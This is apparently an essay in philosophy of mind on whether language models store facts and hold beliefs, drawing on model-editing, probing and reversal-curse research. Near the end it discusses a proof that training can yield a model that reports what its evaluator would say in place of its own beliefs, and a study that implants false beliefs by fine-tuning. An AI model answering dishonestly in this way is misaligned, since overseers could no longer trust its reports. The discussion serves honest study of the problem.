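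Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that such a network has no separate part for each belief, but she argues that a belief spread over many weights can still be a cause. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists rightly say that the gene causes the disease, even if the complex chemical structure that realises it has no special place in biochemistry. This is a good reply to the claim that scattered states can't be causes, but it doesn't give us a way to find out which of them caused a particular answer.

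Andy Clark suggested testing whether a belief led to an action by asking what would have happened without it. If you see a car crash and phone for help, you would not have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but you would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. Clouseau may have reasoned only from his belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Researchers who delete part of a network have the same difficulty if another part can take over.

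A more direct reply is that storage can be distributed and still be discrete. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, claim to have a concrete example. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single distributed representation.

Some arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose that one layer of a network turns a key, a vector for some subject, into a value, a vector for what the network associates with that subject. Let the keys be $k_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $k_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, with the values $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. A single matrix can store both associations:

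$$W = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both answers use all four weights, much as in Network A. But for any input $x$, the first association contributes $v_1(k_1 \cdot x)$ to the output and the second contributes $v_2(k_2 \cdot x)$. When the input is $k_1$, the second contribution is zero because the keys are at right angles. We can also replace $v_1$ with another value without changing the output for $k_2$. So we can tell which association was active, although no weight is used for only one of them.

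A defender of the original argument may object that the discrete things here are directions and not parts of the network. However, Ramsey and colleagues considered the possibility that a network might hide a discrete code, as a word processor can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still erase it without affecting other sentences. They admitted that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that one was likely. In 1990, nobody had much evidence about whether large networks contained such codes.

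Stich also came to doubt that the argument would show that beliefs don't exist, even if its premises were true. Beliefs could exist even if common sense makes many false claims about them, just as the planets existed although astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about them. He suspects there may be no determinate answer to whether a seriously mistaken theory is wrong about real things or is about nothing at all.

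### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies also wrote about connectionist networks in 1990, but he asked when a network knows a rule that nothing in it spells out. Some programs have explicit knowledge, such as a question-answering program that retrieves the statement "Paris is the capital of France" from a database before it answers. A neural network has no such database. It does conform to rules, but a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to one rule about ears and another about pupils. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) presents Paul Smolensky's view as being that a classical theory of some ability describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but the network has no knowledge of the theory, explicit or tacit.

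Davies thought that tacit knowledge could lie between these extremes, and he set three conditions for it. Budding explains them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". The first condition, semantic description, is that the network's inputs and outputs have meanings, so that we can find patterns among them. "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of" both concern the tower's location, and "Paris" completes both. Language models easily meet this condition, since it requires only that the sentences have their conventional meanings, not that the model understand them.

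The second and most important condition, causal systematicity, requires the causes inside the network to match the pattern in the sentences. Davies asks whether there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" behind all the answers about the tower. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers without a common factor. We can distinguish the two kinds of network by intervening, because altering a common factor should change every answer about the tower, while altering one memorised link should change only one. W. V. Quine had asked how we could say which of several rules guides a speaker if all fit her behaviour and she has none in mind. Davies can answer that the effects of an intervention would depend on which rule guides her.

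The third condition, syntactic structure, is that the inputs in a pattern must share a property that makes them engage the common factor. "Syntactic" here refers to that property, not to grammar. A vending machine, for instance, responds to a coin's size and weight, which happen to correlate with its value. Inputs about the Eiffel Tower likewise need some physical feature in common, because a mechanism can't respond directly to their meaning.

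Davies thought that networks with distributed representations failed this third condition. In such a network, the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two phrases share no pattern, nothing guarantees that they engage the same mechanism, and the case for causal systematicity fails too.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict for language models. She proposes that similar inputs need only have nearby vectors, which the embedding layer tends to give them. She thinks nearby vectors are enough to send the inputs along similar routes through the network.

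Her weaker condition may be too weak. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous European landmarks, so their vectors may be close together, but sentences about them need different answers. Weakening the condition may also be unnecessary. In a transformer, a token's embedding is the same vector in every sentence, so any two prompts that contain the name "Eiffel Tower" start with the same embeddings for it. The variation that worried Davies begins in later layers, as the network adds information about context. Even there, two different patterns can share a component along one direction. For example, a unit that depends only on the first number responds to the vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -2)$ in the same way. If networks represent subjects as directions, inputs about the same subject can meet something close to Davies's original condition.

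A prompt might instead say "the iron lattice tower on the Champ de Mars" without naming the tower. This prompt shares few tokens with the others, so an early layer has to map the description to the tower before the inputs have anything relevant in common. Researchers have to test whether a model does this and whether the result then engages the same mechanism as the name does.

### Tracing and rewriting a fact

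Budding's main evidence that language models have causal common factors comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a model stores a fact and then change it. They first used causal tracing, a version of activation patching that corrupts a prompt with random noise instead of swapping in another subject. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the correct answer, "Seattle", much less likely. They then restored one vector at a time to its normal value and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

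Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring only the outputs of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the outputs of attention layers recovered just 1.6. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

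Meng and colleagues then treated an MLP layer as a store of keys and values, an idea they took from Mor Geva and colleagues. An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into a key $k$, whose entries are the activations of the layer's hidden units. The second, $W$, turns the key into a value $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The key might indicate that the subject is the Space Needle, and the value might encode several of its properties, including its location.

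Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes only $W$. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they first find the key $k^*$ that the layer computes at the end of the tower's name, averaged over several contexts. They then search for a value $v^*$ that would lead the rest of the network to answer "Rome". Finally, they look for a new matrix that maps $k^*$ to $v^*$ and disturbs other associations as little as possible. The solution is

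$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*},$$

where $C$ summarises which keys tend to occur in ordinary text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, which means that it always pushes the output in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

A case with two dimensions shows what this does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let $C$ be the identity too. Suppose that the first number in the output favours "Paris" and the second favours "Berlin". The Eiffel Tower has the key $(1, 0)$ and the Brandenburg Gate has the key $(0, 1)$. To move the tower to Berlin, we map $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$:

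$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Brandenburg Gate still gives $(0, 1)$, because its key is at right angles to the tower's. A third landmark, with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, gave $(0.6, 0.8)$ before the edit and now gives $(0, 1.4)$. The edit was not meant to change this landmark, but it removed everything in its output that favoured Paris.

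A better-designed update can protect the third landmark, but only by changing the output for the Brandenburg Gate. The third key is 0.6 times the tower's key plus 0.8 times the gate's, so any matrix that maps the tower's and gate's keys to $(0, 1)$ must map the third to $(0, 1.4)$. A layer with $d$ hidden units can have at most $d$ linearly independent keys. In GPT-2 XL, $d$ is 6,400, and one layer may well have to handle more subjects than that.

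### Superposition and its cost

One way round this limit is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually active together, the networks kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, they kept all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

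The pentagon works because of a threshold. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when one feature is fully active, a reading along each neighbouring direction gives $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ instead of 0. Discarding readings up to that level leaves only the reading for the active feature. But when two features are active at once, their stray readings can add up and look like a third feature. The arrangement therefore lets the network represent more features, with occasional mistakes of this kind.

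In spaces with many dimensions, an edit can disturb other facts much less. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is roughly 0.01 for 6,400 dimensions. If keys were random, editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower would change the output for most other subjects by only about 1% as much as it changed the output for the tower. But keys are not random, and the keys for subjects that resemble the tower probably overlap with its key much more. We should therefore expect edits to affect related facts most, and the damage to accumulate with repeated edits.

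Superposition also gives Ramsey and colleagues a better argument than Network A did. If keys overlap, a stored association contributes a little to answers about other subjects, and there is no sharp line between an active belief and an idle one. But a contribution of 1% is very different from the total entanglement they describe, so in practice discreteness could be a matter of degree.

### What the scores measure

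Meng and colleagues tested their edits on a set of false statements about real subjects. They counted an edit as generalising to a paraphrase if the new answer was more probable than the old one. To test specificity, they asked about other subjects for which the old answer was correct, such as other buildings in Paris, and checked whether that answer was still more probable than the new one. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalised to 96.4% of the paraphrases, and the model passed 75.4% of the specificity tests. For GPT-J, a larger model, the scores were 99.1% and 78.9%.

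Budding notes that perfect causal systematicity would put both scores at 100%. But the unedited GPT-2 XL passed only 78.1% of the specificity tests, so ROME's specificity score is better than it looks. Ordinary further training on the new statements generalised to 87.9% of the paraphrases, but it lowered the specificity score much further, to 40.4%. So ROME changed answers about the intended subject without changing many of the others, roughly as we would expect if the edit targets a causal common factor.

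The scores are limited evidence for the second condition. A new answer counted as a success if it was more probable than the old one, even if it was not the model's first choice. The paraphrases also varied the wording of the question but still named the subject. They tested whether different sentences about "the Eiffel Tower" go through a common point, but left open whether other descriptions of the tower reach the same stored information.

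Later work suggests that editing is less reliable outside such tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues used editing methods to correct models' mistakes on ordinary question-answering tests. The methods succeeded about 38.5% of the time, whereas earlier studies had reported around 96%. Much of the difference came from scoring. The earlier researchers gave the model the correct preceding words at each step and checked only its next word, so an early mistake could not affect the rest of the answer. Yang and colleagues also found that the methods failed badly after 1,000 consecutive edits, which fits the idea that overlapping keys make edits interfere with one another.

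### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing results for individual facts with the success of edits at different layers, and found that tracing gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit. If tracing finds the place where a model stores a fact, that place should be the best one to edit, but edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. The researchers also tried variations on the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In one variation, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

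Based on this result, Budding suggests that causal tracing may not reliably find the common factor, or may find only part of it, because networks often have several layers that do similar work. A fact could be spread over many layers, each adding a little to the same answer.

The result also raises a problem for inferring a common factor from a successful edit. An edit can install a new association that overrides the original one, even if the original is stored elsewhere. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a large enough addition in an early layer may outweigh whatever the later layers contribute about Paris. If so, the answers to the paraphrases change together because the edit has created a common factor, and the model may have had several separate factors before.

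Successful edits are still some evidence about the unedited model. An edit can generalise only if paraphrases already led to similar keys at the edited layer, so the model must process different sentences about the tower in a similar way up to that layer. This supports the third of Davies's conditions more directly than the second. A better test of the second would be to weaken the model's own association, without inserting a new one, and see whether all its answers about the tower's location got worse together while its answers about the tower's height stayed the same.

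### Do edits reach a fact's consequences?

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change a model's answers about which country the tower is in, which river is nearest, and whether a visitor from Paris must cross a border to see it. Budding describes one encouraging case, in which Meng and colleagues edited a model to put the tower in Berlin and it then placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. But a single success could be luck. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested this more systematically in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, with about 5,000 edits and questions about what followed from each. They found that editing methods generally failed to change related answers consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any change to the weights.

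This may be partly because ROME chooses a value that makes the model output "Rome" when prompted for the tower's location, and nothing in the method requires that value to also remove the tower's associations with France or the Seine. Meng and colleagues also note that the associations run in one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits, even though the sentences mean the same thing.

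*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) compares several ways of giving a model a false belief. One test was whether the implanted fact affected answers several steps away, including rough numerical estimates that depended on it. Direct edits to the weights did poorly. Training the model on many artificial documents that treated the fact as true often did much better, unless the fact conflicted with basic knowledge of the world. This shows that weights can hold a new fact in a form that affects many related answers. But the documents may also mention some of the fact's consequences, so the training may teach some of them directly.

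Models can have trouble combining even facts they learned by ordinary training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts, without letting the models write out intermediate steps. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was a real fact from pretraining. So a model's failure to combine two facts is not good evidence that it lacks either one.

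There is better evidence that models combine facts they learned in pretraining. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas that were active between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model seems to retrieve one fact and use the result to retrieve another. An edit to the first association could then affect the final answer, but only if the edited value activates the features that the second step needs, which a value chosen only to produce the word "Rome" might not do.

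### One fact or many?

Whether a language model is causally systematic depends on which pattern of questions we choose. The editing results give reasonable, though indirect, evidence of a common factor behind the model's answers to questions that name the Eiffel Tower and ask where it is. The evidence is much weaker for a wider pattern that includes questions that start from Paris or ask about the nearest river. The model may have several associations that happen to agree, much as an encyclopedia can mention the tower's location in its articles on Paris, the Seine and Gustave Eiffel, so that correcting one article leaves the others unchanged.

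The failure of edits to spread need not reflect a defect in the model's original storage. A person who learns that the tower has moved to Rome can work out, perhaps slowly, what else must change. Directly editing a model's weights leaves out this process. So the failure shows that one association can change without the others, but it doesn't show that they play no common role in the unedited model. Budding calls her evidence preliminary, which seems right, and notes that it comes from an early model. She leaves open whether more recent models also acquire tacit knowledge, though she thinks it reasonable to assume that they do.

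Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense also falls short of belief. Budding leaves open whether it should be called "knowledge", because someone can know a rule tacitly without having the concepts needed to state it. Speakers use their tacit knowledge of grammar mainly to produce and understand sentences, whereas a person can use a belief in almost any kind of reasoning. Davies's conditions also don't require what the system stores to be true or justified, so a model edited to say consistently that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can meet all three, just as a model that says it is in Paris can.

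## Does a network believe what it is disposed to answer?

If a language model answers "Paris" whenever someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, it has at least a disposition to give that answer. Whether it also believes the answer depends on what a belief is, which philosophers dispute.

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are inner sentences in a language of thought. Someone who believes that the tower is in Paris has a sentence with that content in her mind, available when she reasons or decides what to do. Other philosophers share Fodor's approach, called representationalism, but prefer maps to sentences. One map can show the tower as in Paris, north of Lyon and west of Berlin, so a person who thinks with a map may have no separate item for each of these beliefs. On either version, a sentence or map counts as a belief only if it plays the part in reasoning and action that beliefs play, because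 people also represent things that they only imagine.

Dispositionalists define belief without the inner item. For Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. A tourist who wants to see the Eiffel Tower and believes it is in Paris will tend to buy a ticket to Paris. If she buys a ticket to Berlin, she may have a different belief or a different desire, so Stalnaker defines the two together. For Eric Schwitzgebel, her belief also involves dispositions to draw conclusions, such as that the tower is in France, and to have conscious experiences, such as surprise if she arrives and finds it gone.

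Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defend interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour as rational. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Dennett's claim that a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as rational "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs, Dennett adds that explaining the system's behaviour as rational must work better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

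Some AI systems store something close to Fodor's inner sentences outside the network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss simulated characters that Park and colleagues created for a virtual town, Smallville. Each character has a text file that records its observations and goals in English, and a language model uses the relevant parts to plan the character's day. One character, whose file mentioned a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked them what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the sentences in the file to be the character's beliefs and desires, and they argue that its behaviour also meets the conditions for having them on most dispositionalist and interpretationist views. A language model on its own has no such file, and its lasting information is in its weights, where it is much harder to tell what would count as a stored belief.

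### Stored but hard to retrieve

A model can store a fact in its weights and still be unable to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small transformers on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, with details such as birthday, birth city, university and employer. One says that Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996 and spent her early years in Princeton. The researchers chose nearly all the details independently at random. With data of this kind, a model has to recall a detail because it can't work it out from the others (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025). Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

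When the training data included only one biography per person, the models could reproduce the texts but answered few of the questions. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 9.7%, and some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since many of the invented people work in New York. With five versions of each biography, reworded and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to over 96.6%. Larger models and longer training did not make up for the lack of variety.

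Probes suggested an explanation. After training on varied biographies, a nearly linear probe could read a person's details from the activations at her name. After training on single biographies, the details also depended on other words in the text. If the sentence about Princeton always follows the one about October 2, 1996, a model can learn to produce "Princeton" partly from the birthday, so a question that gives only the name leaves out part of the cue. The order of training also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the others, even when each person had only one biography.

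A dispositionalist will deny that the models trained on single biographies believe that Anya grew up in Princeton, because they are disposed to produce the word "Princeton" in only one setting. Fodor could agree, since the stored information does not combine with anything else and so does not function as a belief. These models are a good counterexample to the idea that storing a fact is enough for believing it, but they don't favour either theory.

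Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for information that models hold but do not express. They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and scored every candidate in several ways. They measure knowledge by how often a scoring method $S$ puts a correct answer above an incorrect one:

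$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{number of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The researchers' illustration pairs each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. Ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by asking the model whether each was right did so in five, and a linear probe trained on other questions did so in all eight.

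The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best score based on the model's outputs, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked first a correct answer that the model had never produced in 1,000 attempts. Luck could explain some of these cases, but it is probably a poor explanation overall. The sampled answers were all wrong for 56% of the questions, and the probe ranked the correct answer first in about one in six of those. A random ranking would do equally well against five different wrong answers, but would succeed only about 1% of the time against a hundred, and hard questions probably drew many different wrong answers.

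Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. For a representationalist, it would be hidden belief only if the state the probe reads also guided what the model does, and a probe can't show that. The models they tested were also fairly small.

The best evidence for newer models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies the answer when given the article up to the point where the answer appears. It counts the fact as known if the model usually gets four questions about it right without the article. Two follow the article's order, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall between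 a quarter and a third. They still failed on 11–12% when they could generate intermediate text before answering, which developers call thinking.

Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because encoding requires one success out of two and knowing requires four out of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. But the definitions don't explain why models did much worse on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

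Encoding in Calderon's sense is itself a disposition to supply the answer after a particular passage. The experiment therefore compares a narrow disposition with a broader one, rather than a stored sentence with a disposition. Even the strongest models tested often have only the narrow disposition.

### Facts that work in one direction

If you believe that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, you can normally name her when someone asks who directed it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models often fail at this. The researchers trained models on statements about invented celebrities, some with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of", and others with the description first. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that the names and descriptions were paired at random so that nothing from pretraining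 could help. When the researchers prompted a model in the opposite order from its training, the right answer was no more likely than random words.

The result makes sense if the weights store a fact as a link from a key to a value, as the editing experiments suggest. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting later words from earlier ones, so it strengthens the link from the name to the film but not the link back. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. It reports that GLM, a model whose training includes filling in gaps, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare, and that training on reversed text as well helps a great deal.

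*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that the curse arises because networks don't represent concepts consistently. A network may represent Daphne Barrington one way when it reads her name and another way when it has to predict it. If so, that would be a problem for anyone who hopes to find Fodor's inner sentences in the weights, because those sentences are supposed to have reusable parts. The thought that Daphne directed the film and the thought that the film's director is Daphne are supposed to contain the same symbol for her.

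Recent models do much better on real facts, which may appear in both orders in their training text. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but sometimes fail to retrieve it.

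But a model could pass the multiple-choice test with only a forward link. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from the band's name, retrieve the Boardwalk club and check that it matches the question. Thinking may help in the same way, by letting a model propose several bands and test each one. People have one-way memories too, and most of us struggle to recite the alphabet backwards. We expect someone who believes a fact and has it in mind, though, to see that it can be stated in either direction. Language models can generally do this when the statement is in the prompt, so the difficulty seems to lie in how they store and retrieve facts rather than in how they reason about them.

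### Answers that a model works out

People are ready to agree with many things they have never thought about. Robert Audi argued in 1994 that we should not say they already believed all of these things. The sleeping woman who knows her mother's birthday has a dispositional belief about the date, in the loose sense, but only a disposition to form a belief about whether there is a piano on the Moon. Once awake, she may answer both questions quickly and confidently, so we can't tell from her answers which belief she already had.

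Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's weights hold its dispositional representations, while its activations hold its occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. Audi's distinction complicates this. The weights let a model retrieve the tower's location and also work out that a giraffe is shorter than the tower, which it may never have read. Both abilities last between conversations, but only the first requires the model to have stored the fact it states.

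Calderon and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking for questions that a model could answer with thinking even though it had not encoded the relevant facts. Thinking recovered 5–20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not directly recall. The researchers acknowledge that the answers about unencoded facts could be inferences, educated guesses or facts that their encoding test had missed.

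These cases are awkward for a simple dispositionalist. If being able to reach an answer is enough for believing it, a model that can prove a theorem after hours of work believed the theorem before it started. Requiring the answer to come without intermediate steps would exclude facts that a model has stored but can retrieve only with effort. For the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested, 10–20% of the facts were accessible only with thinking. People also sometimes need a minute to remember a name they have known for years. Audi's distinction therefore depends on how someone reaches an answer, which can't be reliably judged from how long it takes.

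Stored information that never responds to evidence may not count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations do respond to evidence in the prompt, so Helton's condition could allow a model to have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. The model would then believe that the tower is in Paris only while processing text to which the tower is relevant.

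### The search for an inner mark of truth

A model that continues a story about thieves who have carried the Eiffel Tower to Berlin may well represent the tower as being in Berlin, but we would not want to say it believes the story. Representationalists need a way to separate what a network believes from what it only represents. One possibility is that networks mark some contents as true and use the mark in producing their answers.

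Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, devised a way to look for such a mark without telling a probe which statements are true. They turn a question into a pair of texts, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". After removing the average difference between the two groups, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes", they fit a probe $p$ by minimising

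$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second discourages the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, but 0.0025 if they are 0.95 and 0.05. Across six models, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and they stayed accurate when a prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly.

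However, the formula contains no term for truth, so a probe that gave 0.05 to every true statement and 0.95 to every false one would have the same low loss. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, object that other properties also reverse between a statement and its denial, such as whether most people would accept it. If most people thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a probe for popular opinion would score that statement high and its denial low, and its loss would be as low as a truth probe's. They also tested Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains a probe on statements labelled true or false. The probes did well on statements like those in their training data but often did no better than chance on negated versions.

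Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) had more success in *The Geometry of Truth*. They subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction $\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. Directions fitted on one topic often worked on others, especially when the data included statements together with their opposites. Adding the direction while a model processed a false statement made the model more likely to label it true, and subtracting it from a true statement had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when asked to label statements, but not that the direction affects its behaviour when it isn't asked about truth. The statements were also simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments could not show whether the direction tracks what is true or what is commonly believed.

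Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether an inner state is enough like a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the system to be right.
- Coherence: it treats logically related statements consistently, for example by rejecting the negation of what it accepts.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
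- Use: the system relies on it in producing its outputs.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat their four standards for belief as matters of degree, which seems right, since people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. Azaria and Mitchell's probes do badly on coherence. Marks and Tegmark's direction does better on all four standards, though the evidence that the model uses it comes from a narrow task. Gekhman's probe is more accurate than the models' answers on four kinds of question, but without an intervention we can't say whether it meets the standard of use. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herrmann and Levinstein consider the evidence on whether language models have beliefs inconclusive.

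### Could training make a model report its beliefs?

Developers could try to train a network to report its beliefs instead of looking for them inside it. Paul Christiano and colleagues raised this in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The difficult questions are those whose answers the developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee success.

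They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, which gives each possible value of a variable some probability. An answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable, given what it has observed:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \ge P_{\text{agent}}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}.$$

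An honest answer can be false. A football referee who calls a player offside because he trusts a mistaken linesman is honestly reporting what he believes.

Suppose developers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and reward it when it agrees with a human engineer. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples. The model can get full reward by giving its own best guess about the code, or by predicting what the engineer will say. These policies give different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, and no training example has one. If the training method doesn't favor either policy, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, such as consistently thinking that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Friedl and colleagues prove that every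 fully capable agent will then copy the evaluator's judgments.

The proof assumes that the agent describes the world with the same variables as the developers, that each question clearly refers to one of these variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. Real training methods probably favour some equally successful policies over others, because gradient descent finds some solutions more readily. This could favour honest models or dishonest ones. The main theorem shows only that training can produce a dishonest model, not how likely this is. It also does not cover feedback based on a model's activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. Developers who tried this would first need a probe that reliably finds beliefs.

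The proof assumes that the agent has beliefs, so it can't show that any network does. It does describe how a model's answers could systematically differ from its beliefs, if it has any. Interpretationists can accept this, because answering questions is only part of what an agent does. If a model approves a piece of code but always avoids using it in its own programs, its behaviour as a whole suggests that it believes the code is faulty.

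### Is there a stable believer?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) give a much simpler argument that ChatGPT has beliefs. They observe that it answers questions and makes suggestions, and they take these descriptions literally. They argue that answering a question implies knowing something, and that knowing it implies believing it. They use similar steps to conclude that ChatGPT has desires and intentions. They don't think it must first satisfy a philosophical theory of belief, and they respond to objections about its mistakes by noting that people make mistakes too.

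Cappelen and Dever are right that mistakes are compatible with having beliefs. But we can usually infer what people believe from their answers because those answers tend to go with many other abilities, such as recognising the same fact in a different form. The experiments on retrieval and reversal show that we can't assume this of language models. The argument is therefore strongest for facts that a model can use in many ways, which is also where it is least needed.

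Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against existing theories instead, and reach a more cautious conclusion. They think representationalists, who can study a network's inner states directly, can argue for belief more easily than interpretationists, who need behaviour that makes sense as the pursuit of goals. Coding agents provide some of the best evidence of such behaviour. They divide a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when a test fails, and a natural explanation of an edit is that the agent believes a function contains a bug. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the goals, that agents start each session without memories of earlier ones, and that training and instructions may pull their behaviour in different directions. The point about users seems weak, since an employee who carries out someone else's plan still has beliefs about how to do so.

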